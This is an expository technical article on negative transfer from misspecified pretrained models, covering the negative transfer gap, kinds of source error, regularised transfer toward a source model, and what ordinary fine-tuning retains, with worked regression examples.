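# Negative transfer from misspecified pretrained models: when a source model hurts a learner, and what can be guaranteed against it

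## What does it mean for a pretrained model to hurt a learner?

Transfer learning means reusing what a model has learned on one task to do better on another. For example, someone who wants to classify tumours in medical scans may have too few labelled images to train a large neural network from scratch. The usual remedy is to take a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs and adjust it to the scans. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, give typical sizes of 1.3 million images for pretraining and some hundreds of labelled medical images. This often works well, but sometimes the adjusted network does worse than one trained on the scans alone, which researchers call negative transfer.

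Some of the earliest work on transfer found that pretraining can hurt a learner. Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published a paper on transfer in neural networks in 1976, and *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020) describes the experiments that went with that early work. A small network learned to recognise letters drawn on a coarse grid. It needed two presentations to tell A from B when it started blank, but eight after it had learned E and F. Earlier training helped in other pairings, such as E, F and T, which took twelve presentations from a blank start and three after A, B and T. Harm here meant a longer training sequence, and Bozinovski proves that for two different patterns some sequence always overcomes the earlier training.

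Later studies mostly hold the target data fixed and measure error, since the learner has few labelled examples. In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) used data from 21 people to try to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation, given between 2 and 32 of that person's past decisions plus the decisions of somebody else. They fitted a simple probabilistic classifier to each of the two people and pulled the two sets of parameters together. Data from a similar person improved the predictions, data from a dissimilar person made them worse, and both effects faded as they added more of the target person's own decisions.

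### The setting

In the target task, pairs of inputs and outputs (X, Y) follow a distribution P_T, and the learner has n labelled examples from it. In the source task, pairs follow another distribution, P_S. The source model, or pretrained model, is a function f_S already fitted to data from P_S. Target-only learning, or learning from scratch, uses only the n target examples.

Most of the theory concerns regression, where Y is a number and the error of a predictor f is the average squared difference between its prediction and Y on fresh target pairs, E[(f(X) − Y)²]. Even the best possible predictor f*, which returns the average of Y at each X, has some error because of the noise in Y. The excess risk of f is its error minus the error of f*, and for squared error it equals E[(f(X) − f*(X))²]. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (Boharon and Dar, 2026) splits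 the test error of linear models in the same way, into the noise variance plus a squared distance between the learned coefficients and the true ones. At the paper's noise variance of 0.1, two methods with similar test errors of 0.11 and 0.13 would have excess risks of 0.01 and 0.03, so the second would have three times the avoidable error of the first.

It also matters whether the learner gets the source data or only the model. A learner with the data can pool them with the target examples, reweight them or discard some, while a learner with only the model cannot redo the original fit. Having the data is not always safer, though. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) compares fitting the pooled data with building on the pretrained estimate. For one source, pooling gave the lower error, and both methods beat target-only learning. For two other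 sources, pooling did worse than target-only learning at a level of shift where the pretrained estimate still roughly matched it. Pooling treats source examples like target examples, so it plausibly helps most when the tasks agree and hurts most when they don't.

### The negative transfer gap

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) describes the phenomenon as source knowledge that "undesirably reduces the learning performance in the target domain". Reduces it compared with what? Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, give a definition that settles this. Take a learning algorithm A, source data S and target data T, and write R for the error on the target distribution. The negative transfer gap is

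R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)),

the error with the source minus the error of the same algorithm without it. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. (Some authors reverse the sign and speak of a transfer gain.)

*Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) restates the gap for pretrained models as the target error of a pretrained model after adaptation to T, minus the target error of a model trained from scratch on T. This gap measures the effect of the pretrained model itself. In their experiments on photographs, Wang and colleagues instead gave every deep method the same image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested the effect of a further source dataset.

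In one of those experiments, the sign of the gap depended on how much labelled target data the learner had. The source was a set of product pictures from Amazon and the target a set of photographs from a digital camera, with the same 31 categories of object in both. Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the source, giving each picture a 70 per cent chance of heavy distortion and, independently, a 70 per cent chance of a random label. They then trained a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that make source and target hard to tell apart. With no labelled target images the gap was −17.2 percentage points of accuracy, so even this source helped. With labels on 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the target training images the gap was 1.2, 8.9 and 18.8 points. The source was the same throughout, but as labels were added, accuracy rose from 21 to 71 per cent with it and from about 4 to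 about 89 per cent without it. A variant of the algorithm that gave less weight to source examples unlike the target ones reduced the last gap to −0.8, but only a learner who has the source data can use it.

The same reversal appears in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, derive exact errors for linear regression with and without pooled source data. Take the simplest case of their formulas: one coefficient, no penalty, inputs with an average square of 1, noise variance σ² in both tasks. The source coefficient differs from the target coefficient by δ, and there are N source examples. Then

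- target-only error = σ²/n
- pooled error = (N/(n + N))² δ² + σ²/(n + N).

The δ² term is the error caused by the difference between the tasks. The other term is noise, which is smaller than σ²/n because pooling averages over more examples. Pooling reduces the total error exactly when δ² < σ²(1/n + 1/N). The values for σ² = 1, δ = 0.2 and N = 1,000 are as follows.

| Target examples n | Target-only excess risk | Pooled excess risk | Gap |
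|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0402 | −0.0598 |
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0390 | −0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0340 | +0.0240 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0105 | +0.0095 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | +0.0003 |

Pooling helps up to 25 target examples and hurts from 26 onwards. The gap is widest at about 135 examples and then narrows, because the target data eventually swamp the source. So the growing gap that Wang and colleagues found and the fading effects that Rosenstein and colleagues found need not conflict; a gap can do both at different sample sizes. (The method of Rosenstein and colleagues could also loosen the tie between two people as evidence came in, which probably brought its losses down sooner.)

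### Worse than which baseline?

Wang and colleagues rightly insist on comparing the same algorithm with and without the source data, because only this comparison isolates the effect of the source. If the baseline were the best target-only algorithm, a transfer algorithm that ignored its source data would show negative transfer whenever some other algorithm performed better, even though the source had no effect on it. Negative transfer could never occur if we compared the best transfer algorithm with the best target-only algorithm, since a transfer algorithm can ignore the source and do exactly what the target-only algorithm does.

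But a person deciding whether to use a pretrained model wants to know whether they could do better with only their own data. The answer can depend on which network trained on that data is used for comparison. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared ten large pretrained models of DNA sequences with networks trained only on the target data, over eighteen prediction tasks. The best pretrained model had an average score of 0.725. Two ordinary convolutional networks, a standard design for images adapted to sequences, scored 0.694 and 0.680. Four of the ten pretrained models beat 0.694, so the best ones look worthwhile in this comparison. Xu and colleagues then let an automated search choose the filter sizes and spacings of the same two networks and tune their training settings, still using only target data. The result scored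 0.761, higher than all ten pretrained models.

This comparison shows that someone with the target data and some patience could have done better than the pretrained models of the time. It does not show negative transfer in the sense of Wang and colleagues, because the winning network and the pretrained models have different architectures, and the pretrained models might have done even worse if trained from scratch. The tuning may also have been uneven, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people who fine-tune pretrained models do not always tune the settings. *FoMoH* (2025), an evaluation of pretrained models for health records, provides similar but narrower evidence. It took three tasks in which at least one pretrained model had trailed a conventional baseline and fine-tuned the models with up to 100,000 training samples. Fine-tuning did not consistently close the gap, and it made predictions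 worse for some rare conditions. Because the evaluators picked the tasks for their difficulty, the result is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

Rosenstein and colleagues had encountered the same ambiguity on a small scale. Their method almost always did at least as well as pooling everyone's data, but for many pairs of people it did worse than using the target person's data alone.

In theoretical work, the baseline can be the best possible target-only method. Boharon and Dar use optimally tuned ridge regression, which no target-only method can improve on in their Gaussian setting. In other work, a report of negative transfer, or of its absence, means little unless we know which target-only method was the baseline and how carefully it was tuned.

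### Four ways for a source model to be wrong

Discussions of negative transfer often conflate four faults that have different causes and remedies. A small regression example distinguishes them.

**The source model can fit its own domain poorly.** A learner can then receive a bad model even when the source and target tasks are identical. Suppose both tasks have the same true linear relation, with 100 coefficients, but the source model is trained on only 50 examples. Infinitely many coefficient vectors fit those examples perfectly, and the common choice is the one with the smallest norm. Boharon and Dar show that, for Gaussian inputs spread equally in all directions, this choice shrinks the coefficients on average by the ratio of examples to coefficients. Here that ratio is one half, so a true coefficient of 2 is estimated as 1 on average.

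**The target relation differs.** Suppose the source model has learned the source relation, y = 2x, exactly, but the target relation is y = 3x, with the same input distribution in both tasks. This is concept shift. If the mean of x² is 1, the source model has an excess risk of 1 on the target. More source data would not reduce this risk, though it would have corrected the shrunken coefficients in the previous example.

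**The inputs differ.** Under covariate shift, the output depends on the input in the same way in the source and the target, but the target inputs fall in a different region. Suppose y = x² without noise and the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The best straight line is then y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of about 0.006. If the target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, the same line has a mean squared error of about 1.34, roughly 240 times as large.

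In that example, the shift did harm only because the source model fitted a straight line to a curve. A source model that had learned y = x² exactly would have transferred without loss. Something similar may explain why Wang and colleagues found that the gap remained negative for all three methods they tried, even when they distorted every source image. They used two closely similar collections of photographs and left the labels correct. Their result is reassuring for flexible networks on similar photographs, but it doesn't show that a rigid model is safe when it has to extrapolate.

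**The class of functions is too small.** Suppose the source model is y = x, the target relation is y = x + x² on inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the learner keeps the source model and adds only a constant to it. The best constant is 1/3, which leaves an excess risk of 4/45, about 0.089, however many examples the learner sees. The method is misspecified because it cannot express the target relation. Whether this is also negative transfer depends on the baseline. A target-only learner restricted to straight lines ends up with the same excess risk, so the source does no harm relative to that baseline. But a target-only learner that can fit quadratics drives its excess risk toward zero as data accumulate, and with enough data it does much better than the transfer method.

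More target data can repair only some of these problems. Plested and Gedeon give the standard decomposition of excess error into approximation error, which is how far the best function in the chosen class lies from the truth, and estimation error, which comes from finding that function with finite data. More examples reduce only the estimation error, so target data can correct the halved coefficients and the wrong slope. They can also correct the straight line, which becomes y = 3x − 13/6 when refitted to target inputs between 1 and 2, and its error drops back to 0.006. The remaining 0.006 is approximation error, as is the 0.089 left by the constant correction, and removing either requires a richer class of functions rather than more target data.

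Even a repairable fault is repaired only if the method lets the target examples outweigh the source, and many methods do this only slowly. Plested and Gedeon note that a pretrained network's weights tend not to move far during fine-tuning, especially when the target set is small, so features that do not suit the new task can remain afterwards.

### Smoothness and minimax rates

Statisticians usually use a minimax rate to describe how quickly more data reduce the estimation error. The rate is defined for a class of possible true functions. A learning method's worst-case excess risk is its expected excess risk on the function in the class where it does worst. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case excess risk that any method can achieve with n examples, and the minimax rate is the speed at which the minimax risk falls as n grows. The rate is a property of the problem, so it is a common standard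 for methods with and without a source model.

For functions of d inputs the standard rate is n^(−2m/(2m+d)), where m is the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of derivatives it has that stay bounded. A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Estimate the function at a point from the examples in a window of width h around it. A function of smoothness m departs from a simple local fit by about h^m, which contributes h^(2m) to the squared error. The window catches about n·h^d examples, so noise contributes about 1/(n·h^d). A wide window makes the departure worse and a narrow one makes the noise worse. The two balance when h is about n^(−1/(2m+d)), and substituting that width gives the rate. (The harder half of the theorem, that no cleverer method does better in the worst case, needs a separate argument.)

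With m = 2 and a single input, the exponent is 4/5, and halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many examples. With ten inputs, the exponent is 2/7, and halving the error takes about 11 times as many. A good source model is therefore very attractive in high dimensions, because it could replace the many target examples otherwise needed to reduce the error.

Rates ignore constant factors, however, so comparing them can fail to reveal negative transfer. In the one-coefficient example above, both the target-only error and the pooled error eventually fall in proportion to 1/n, the best possible rate for that problem. Yet the pooled error is larger at every sample size from 26 upwards, and at 10,000 examples it is still about four times the target-only error. A fallback guarantee, which limits the damage from a poor source, can therefore hold in terms of rates even when the learner would have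 done better without the source model.

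## When does pulling the learner towards the source model do harm?

Regularised transfer fits a model to the target data while penalising distance from the source model. The result is a compromise between the two, and if the source model is wrong, it can be worse than a model fitted to the target data alone. The simple case of estimating a single number is enough to show when this happens.

### One mean and one guess

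Suppose a learner wants to know the mean μ of a target quantity with variance s². It has n independent observations, whose average has an expected squared error of s²/n. It also has a guess g from a source model, which misses μ by D. The learner mixes the two with a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimate = (1 − w) × sample mean + w × g.

The estimate misses μ by (1 − w) times the error of the sample mean, plus wD. The sample mean is right on average, so the cross term vanishes after squaring, and the expected squared error is

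(1 − w)² s²/n + w² D².

The first term is noise, which the mixing reduces. The second is the error that comes in with the source. Target-only learning has an error of s²/n, so the source does harm exactly when

D² > ((2 − w)/w) × s²/n.

For w = 0.5 this becomes D² > 3s²/n. The values for s² = 1 are as follows.

| Source error D | Target examples n | Sample mean | Mixture with w = 0.5 | Mixture with the best w |
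|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0125 | 0.0080 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0725 | 0.0345 |

A source that is off by 0.1 helps below 300 observations and hurts above that number. One that is off by 0.5 hurts from 13 observations onwards. The sample mean keeps improving with more data, but the mixture still gives half its weight to the source, so its error can never fall below w²D², where w is that weight and D is how far off the source is.

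The last column uses the weight that minimises the error,

w* = (s²/n) / (s²/n + D²),

which is 0.8, 0.2 and 0.14 in the three rows. The resulting error is D² × (s²/n)/(s²/n + D²), which is smaller than s²/n whenever the sample mean has any noise at all. A learner that knew the size of D would therefore never suffer negative transfer in this problem. It would not even need to know it precisely, because harm begins only when the weight exceeds 2w*. Real learners don't know D, and estimating the weight from data has a cost of its own.

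The earlier pooling formula is the special case w = N/(n + N), where N is the number of source examples and D² averages δ² + s²/N for tasks that differ by δ. *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression* (2021) similarly shows that pooling and fine-tuning give estimators of the same form in linear models with many coefficients. It also finds that the gain from transfer depends on the input, so one source model can improve some predictions and worsen others.

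The effect of a fixed λ as data accumulate depends on whether the learner adds the penalty to the summed loss or the average loss. If it minimises the summed loss plus the penalty, Σ(yᵢ − b)² + λ(b − g)², the weight on the source is λ/(n + λ), which falls as n grows. The best λ is then s²/D² at every sample size, and any λ up to twice that value is harmless. If it minimises the average loss plus λ(b − g)², the weight stays at λ/(1 + λ) as n grows, so the learner has to lower λ in proportion to 1/n or the source will eventually do harm. The mixtures with w = 0.5 in the table correspond to λ = 1 with the average loss.

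### Many coefficients

In linear regression, let b_S be the coefficients of the source model. The learner chooses the coefficients b that minimise

(1/n) Σ(⟨b, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)² + λ‖b − b_S‖²,

where ⟨b, xᵢ⟩ is the prediction for input xᵢ. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2018), in *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*, use the established name for this method, biased regularisation. Setting b_S to zero gives ordinary ridge regression. They also show that the method amounts to fitting a small linear correction to the errors of the source model, which makes it a relative of offset transfer.

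The mixing now happens separately in each principal direction of the target inputs. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) derives the weights for an approximately quadratic loss, and they are exact for least squares. If the inputs have mean square e along a direction, the source gets weight λ/(e + λ) there. With λ = 1, this weight is 0.2 where e = 4 and 0.8 where e = 0.25, so more of the error in the source coefficients remains where the target inputs vary less. However, coefficient errors in those directions also affect predictions less. A source error of D along a direction adds eλ²D²/(e + λ)² to the excess risk. This is 0.16D² in both examples, and it is largest where e = λ, at 0.25λD².

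Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, find the best penalty when the inputs spread equally in all directions and the two tasks' coefficients are randomly related. For the summed loss, the best λ is σ²/C, where σ² is the target noise variance and C is the mean squared error of a source coefficient as a guess at the corresponding target coefficient. This is the same rule as s²/D² for the mean.

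C has two parts: the difference between the tasks and the source model's own estimation error. Dar and colleagues take the source model to be the minimum-norm fit to its data. When this model has almost exactly as many coefficients as source examples, its expected squared error is infinite. Any positive penalty then gives an infinite expected error on the target, even if the tasks are identical. In their experiments with 64 target and 128 source examples, transfer removed the peak in error that minimum-norm target-only learning has near 64 coefficients but introduced another near 128. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) gives numerical evidence that the same two parts determine the outcome for methods that resist outliers.

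When there are more target examples than coefficients, pulling towards the source model with the best penalty never does worse than unpenalised least squares. It can still do worse than ridge regression, which pulls towards zero. Dar and colleagues show that, when both methods use their best penalties, transfer does better than ridge regression if the source coefficients are on average closer to the target coefficients than zero is.

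When a learner has fewer examples than coefficients, making the penalty tiny does not remove a bad source model's influence. Many coefficient vectors fit the target data equally well, and even a tiny penalty selects the one nearest the source. Boharon and Dar show that a poor source can therefore make the learner do worse than the minimum-norm fit. To ignore the source, the learner has to replace it with another reference point, such as zero.

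### The Kuzborskij and Orabona bounds

The formulas above require knowing how the source and target coefficients relate. Kuzborskij and Orabona instead prove bounds that apply to any source model with bounded predictions, linear or not. These bounds depend on R_S, the average loss of the source model on fresh target examples. Unlike the excess risk, R_S includes the noise in the outputs.

The learner keeps the source prediction and adds a linear correction ⟨b, x⟩, choosing b to minimise the average loss plus λΩ(b). The inputs have norm at most 1 and the source predictions lie between −1 and 1. The loss is non-negative and at most M for the learned predictor, and its slope changes at a rate of at most H. The penalty Ω is strongly convex with constant ν, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as (ν/2)‖b‖². Several source models may be combined, in which case R_S refers to the combination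 and ρ limits the size of the combining weights, as measured by Ω. Write κ = H/ν and let λ ≤ κ. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−η), the target error R(h) of the learned predictor and its training error R̂(h) satisfy

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + O( κR_S/(λ√n) + κ√(ρR_S/(λn)) + Mη/(n log(1 + √(Mη/u))) ),

where u = R_S(n + κ√n/λ) + κ√(ρnR_S/λ), and O(·) hides a constant factor.

If R_S is zero, the O(·) term vanishes and training error equals target error. With squared loss this requires noiseless data, as Kuzborskij and Orabona acknowledge. If R_S is small, the gap between the two errors shrinks as 1/n until n reaches about 1/R_S, so a source with a risk of 0.01 gives fast learning for roughly the first hundred examples. After that the gap shrinks as 1/√n, with a smaller constant for a better source. If R_S is large, the bound becomes 1/(λ√n) up to constants, the usual rate for regularised least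 squares without a source.

A second theorem compares the learner with the best correction whose size Ω(b) is at most τ. It requires κ ≤ 1 and a value of λ that depends on R_S. With high probability, the difference in target error is

O( √(κτ) (√R_S + (ρR_S)^(1/4))/n^(1/4) + (κτ²)^(1/4) (R_S^(1/4) + (ρR_S)^(1/8))/n^(3/8) + √(R_S/n) + 1/n ).

If the source is perfect, only the 1/n term remains. When the source has a fixed positive risk, the first term eventually dominates, and halving that term takes sixteen times as many examples.

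A bad source can do harm even though the first bound returns to the usual rate, because that bound only limits the gap between training and target error, and a bad source can raise both. The problem of estimating a mean from bounded observations is an example. With x = 1, squared loss and λ = 1, it satisfies the conditions of the theorem with κ = 1, and the source gets a weight of 0.5. If D = 0.5, the training and target errors both approach s² + 0.0625, so the gap between them closes as the theorem implies, but the target error of the sample mean approaches s², which is lower.

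The second theorem does bound the target error, but only relative to the best predictor within a limited distance of the source. If the source is far from the truth, that predictor may be poor too. The learner would also need to know R_S to set λ as the theorem requires. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the goal of this kind of transfer as learning a better model than is possible from target data alone. The bounds explain why a good source speeds up learning, but they don't guarantee that a given source will lead to such a model.

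### Penalties on absolute differences

A squared penalty pulls harder the further the learner moves from the source, whereas an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute difference, pulls with the same force at every distance. A very wrong source therefore does much less damage under an L1 penalty. In the mean problem, suppose the learner chooses the estimate b to minimise ½(sample mean − b)² + λ|b − g|. If the sample mean lies within λ of the guess g, the estimate is g. Otherwise it is the sample mean moved by λ towards g. With 25 observations, s² = 1, λ = 0.2 and a guess that is off by 5, the expected squared error is about 0.08, compared with 6.26 for the half-and-half mixture.

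Takada and Fujisawa (2020), in *Transfer Learning via ℓ1 Regularization*, use this idea in a method they call Transfer Lasso. It minimises

(1/2n) Σ(yᵢ − ⟨b, xᵢ⟩)² + λ( α‖b‖₁ + (1 − α)‖b − b_S‖₁ ),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the second leaves many exactly at their source values. With α = 1 the method ignores the source and becomes the ordinary Lasso, a standard method for problems in which few features matter.

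Suppose only k of p coefficients are nonzero, and let Δ be the error of the source coefficients. Under standard conditions on the noise and features, Takada and Fujisawa prove that an accurate source gives a squared error of order k log p/n, which is almost the minimax rate. If ‖Δ‖₁ does not shrink as n grows and α is below 1, their bound is of order ‖Δ‖₁√(log p/n). They conclude that "negative transfer can happen but not severely". The error still goes to zero, but the second bound falls much more slowly than the first. For p = 100 and ‖Δ‖₁ = k, ignoring constants, the second bound is about 3 times the first at 50 examples and 33 times the first at 5,000.

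The slower rate comes from sources with many small errors. Suppose the features don't overlap, α = 0 and λ = 0.1. One source coefficient that is wrong by 1 adds about λ² = 0.01 to the squared error, because the learner corrects most of the mistake using the data. Ten coefficients that are each wrong by 0.1 have the same total absolute error, but the learner can leave them all at their source values, which adds 0.1 to the squared error.

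Takada and Fujisawa also ran simulations with 500 source examples, 50 target examples and 100 features, replacing a growing share of the source's relevant features in the target. Transfer Lasso had the lowest error at almost every level of change. Pooling did better when nothing changed, and the target-only Lasso did slightly better when most features changed. Cross-validation chose α from five values, including 1, which makes Transfer Lasso ignore the source completely. Its slightly higher error when most features changed is probably due to choosing α from 50 examples.

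### Penalties on network weights

Researchers had used biased regularisation with fixed features for years before Li and colleagues tested it systematically on deep image networks in 2018. Fine-tuning usually included weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero and so away from the pretrained values. Li and colleagues replaced it with a penalty they named L2-SP, for "starting point": (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖², where w⁰ holds the pretrained weights. They kept ordinary weight decay only for the new output layer.

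Compared with weight decay, L2-SP raised the accuracy of a 101-layer network from 79.6 to 84.2 per cent on indoor scenes and from 81.4 to 85.1 per cent on dog breeds. On a general object collection, the gain was 2.0 points with 30 training images per class and 1.1 points with 60. L2-SP also helped when the source photographs were less similar to the target ones. An L1 version did worse than L2-SP, and in one case worse than weight decay. Li and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimising the L1 penalty. All of these comparisons start from the same pretrained network, so they show that L2-SP uses a source better than weight decay does, but not whether either method beats training from scratch.

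The advantage of this pull over weight decay is also less general than it first appeared. In *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) searched more widely over training settings on seven image datasets and found that penalties towards the initial model do not necessarily help on datasets unlike the source, and that weight decay can do as well once its settings are tuned. This agrees with the linear theory, in which the value of the pull depends on how close the source is to the target.

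Distance between weights is also a crude measure of how much a network's behaviour has changed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning suppressed rules that language models had learned earlier, and the strongest penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights barely reduced this effect. Suppressing the rules required only a small change in the weights. The same penalty delayed or prevented the loss of the models' internal representations.

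### Training the source for transfer

So far the source model has been given. Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, asks how one should train it if its purpose is to help on another task. Both steps use ridge regression with more coefficients than examples. The source fit pulls towards zero, and the target fit pulls towards the source fit. Let θ_S and θ_T be the true source and target coefficients, and define their alignment as

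A = ⟨θ_S, θ_T⟩/‖θ_S‖².

The multiple of θ_S closest to θ_T is Aθ_S. So if A is between 0 and 1, θ_S is too large for the target task even when it is right for the source task.

For example, suppose a model has a single coefficient, whose true value is 2 in the source task and 1 in the target task, and the unshrunk source estimate has a noise variance of 1. Multiplying the estimate by c gives an expected squared error of (2c − 2)² + c² on the source task, which is smallest at c = 0.8. The expected squared error on the target task is (2c − 1)² + c², which is smallest at c = 0.4. The source model with c = 0.8 has an error of 1.0 on the target task, the same as guessing zero, while the one with c = 0.4 has an error of 0.2.

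Hedges's theorem is that, when inputs are spread equally in all directions, the best source penalty for transfer differs from the best penalty for the source task unless A is 1. The best penalty for transfer is stronger when A is between 0 and 1, and weaker when A is above 1. The proof mistakenly replaces the average of a squared random matrix with the square of its average. With twice as many coefficients as source examples and a source penalty of 0.01, the alignment in the resulting formula must outweigh a noise term of about 101 times the source noise variance, but the correct multiple is about 1.9. Correcting the calculation does not change the direction of the result for either range of A.

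The simulations support that direction. With 500 coefficients, 250 source examples and 50 target examples, the best source penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best one for the source task at A = 0.8, and about 0.7 times at A = 1.2. Hedges then trained small networks on digits, photographs and newsgroup posts, and fine-tuned them on other classes from the same collections. The best weight decay for transfer was about 1,000, 10 and 100 times the best value for the source task, respectively. For digits and photographs, the best value for transfer was the largest one tried, so the true optimum may be higher. Because these networks used ordinary fine-tuning rather than L2-SP, they support the general idea more than the theorem.

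*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) finds that, when combining both datasets improves the rate, a source penalty that depends only on the source data gives the best rate for a whole family of targets. These targets share the source's true coefficients and differ only in how their inputs are spread. This corresponds to A = 1, the one case in which Hedges also finds no conflict, so the two results only appear to disagree.

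### Does more target data change the answer?

Hedges also concludes that when inputs are spread equally in all directions, "if transfer helps with 10 target samples, it helps with 10,000". In the mean example, a source that is off by 0.1 helps at 25 observations but hurts at 400. Both results can hold because Hedges compares transfer with ridge regression that pulls towards zero with the same penalty, whereas the mean example compares it with an average that has no penalty.

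In the mean problem, pulling towards zero with weight w gives an error of (1 − w)²s²/n + w²μ². The noise term is the same as for transfer, so the transfer error minus this error is w²(D² − μ²). Transfer has the lower error whenever the source model's estimate is closer to μ than zero is. The sample size affects only the size of the difference, through w. The following values use s² = 1, μ = 1 and D = 0.5.

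| Target examples n | Source, w = 0.5 | Zero, w = 0.5 | Sample mean | Zero, best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 | 0.2500 | 0.2000 |
| 25 | 0.0725 | 0.2600 | 0.0400 | 0.0385 |
| 400 | 0.0631 | 0.2506 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Pulling towards the source does better than an equal pull towards zero in every row. It does better than the sample mean, or a pull towards zero with the best weight, only in the first. So the baseline does explain the disagreement, but only if it both shrinks towards zero and is as badly tuned as the transfer method. If both methods use their best weights, the comparison again doesn't depend on the sample size, which is why the condition that Dar and colleagues derive for tuned methods doesn't contain it either.

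Hedges's baseline is more natural with fewer examples than coefficients, the case that the theory covers. As the penalties go to zero, transfer wins there when

2⟨θ_S, θ_T⟩ > ‖θ_S‖² + σ_S² p/(p − n_S − 1),

where p is the number of coefficients, n_S the number of source examples and σ_S² the source noise variance. Without source noise, this says that θ_S is closer to θ_T than zero is. The target data say nothing about p − n directions, and in those the learner has to rely on either zero or the source. More target examples reduce the number of such directions, so the benefit or harm shrinks in proportion to (p − n)/p but keeps its sign. A case with 10,000 target examples therefore needs a model with more than 10,000 coefficients. Once the examples outnumber the coefficients, unpenalised least squares becomes a serious competitor, and a fixed weight on a wrong source will eventually lose to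 it.

In an experiment by Shabanzadeh and colleagues, the benefit of the source did depend on the amount of target data. They trained GPT-2 small on educational web pages and then on Python code. With a fixed amount of source text, fine-tuning had a lower loss than training on code alone when there was little code, but the gap gradually closed as the amount of code grew. Extra passes over the code also weakened the advantage of starting from a model trained on more source text.

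## What does fine-tuning keep from a bad source model?

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the source weights and changes them step by step to reduce error on the target data, with no penalty for moving away from the source model. Enough steps can sometimes remove the source model's error, but when the model has more parameters than the target data can determine, part of that error remains however long training lasts.

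### The nearest solution

In linear regression, fine-tuning starts at the source coefficients b_S and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. For half the average squared error, the gradient is

(1/n) Σ(⟨b, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The total change from b_S is therefore also a weighted sum of the training inputs, after any number of steps. If a direction is perpendicular to every training input, the coefficients never move along it.

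With d coefficients and n examples, where d is larger than n, there are at least d − n such directions. Many coefficient vectors then fit the data exactly, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to one of them, b̂. Let b′ be any other exact fit. Since b′ and b̂ make the same predictions on the training inputs, their difference is perpendicular to all of those inputs, while b̂ − b_S is a sum of them. By Pythagoras's theorem,

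‖b′ − b_S‖² = ‖b′ − b̂‖² + ‖b̂ − b_S‖².

So b̂ is closer to the source than any other exact fit. By the same argument, gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm.

Suppose the true coefficients are (3, 1), the source coefficients are (2, 5), and the only target example has input (1, 1) and output 4. The source model predicts 7, so fine-tuning subtracts 1.5 from both coefficients and stops at (0.5, 3.5). This fits the example perfectly but moves the first coefficient further from its true value. The squared distance from the true coefficients falls only from 17 to 12.5. Training from zero instead ends at (2, 2), with a squared distance of 2.

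Without noise, the true coefficients b* also fit the data, so the final error is the part of b_S − b* that is perpendicular to the training inputs. When d = 100, n = 20 and the inputs are spread equally in all directions, the examples determine 20 of the 100 directions, so fine-tuning removes on average 20 per cent of the squared source error and leaves 80 per cent. Starting from zero is the same as using a source model with b_S = 0, so it leaves on average 80 per cent of ‖b*‖². The following table gives the average excess risk when ‖b*‖² = 1.

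| Start | Initial squared error | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good source | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Zero | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Source with every sign reversed | 4 | 3.20 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Starting from the reversed source gives four times the error of starting from zero at every sample size, although the absolute harm shrinks as the sample grows. Noise in the target outputs adds the same amount of error to every row, σ²n/(d − n − 1) on average, so it does not change the order of the rows.

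Once the examples outnumber the coefficients, there is normally only one least-squares solution, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. But training usually stops before then. In a direction where the inputs have mean square e, each step of size η multiplies the distance to the least-squares solution by 1 − ηe. With η = 0.1 and e = 4, almost none of the initial distance remains after 20 steps. With e = 0.04, 67 per cent remains after 100 steps. Stopping early therefore acts much like an explicit penalty on distance from the source model. Both leave most of the source error in the directions where the target inputs vary least.

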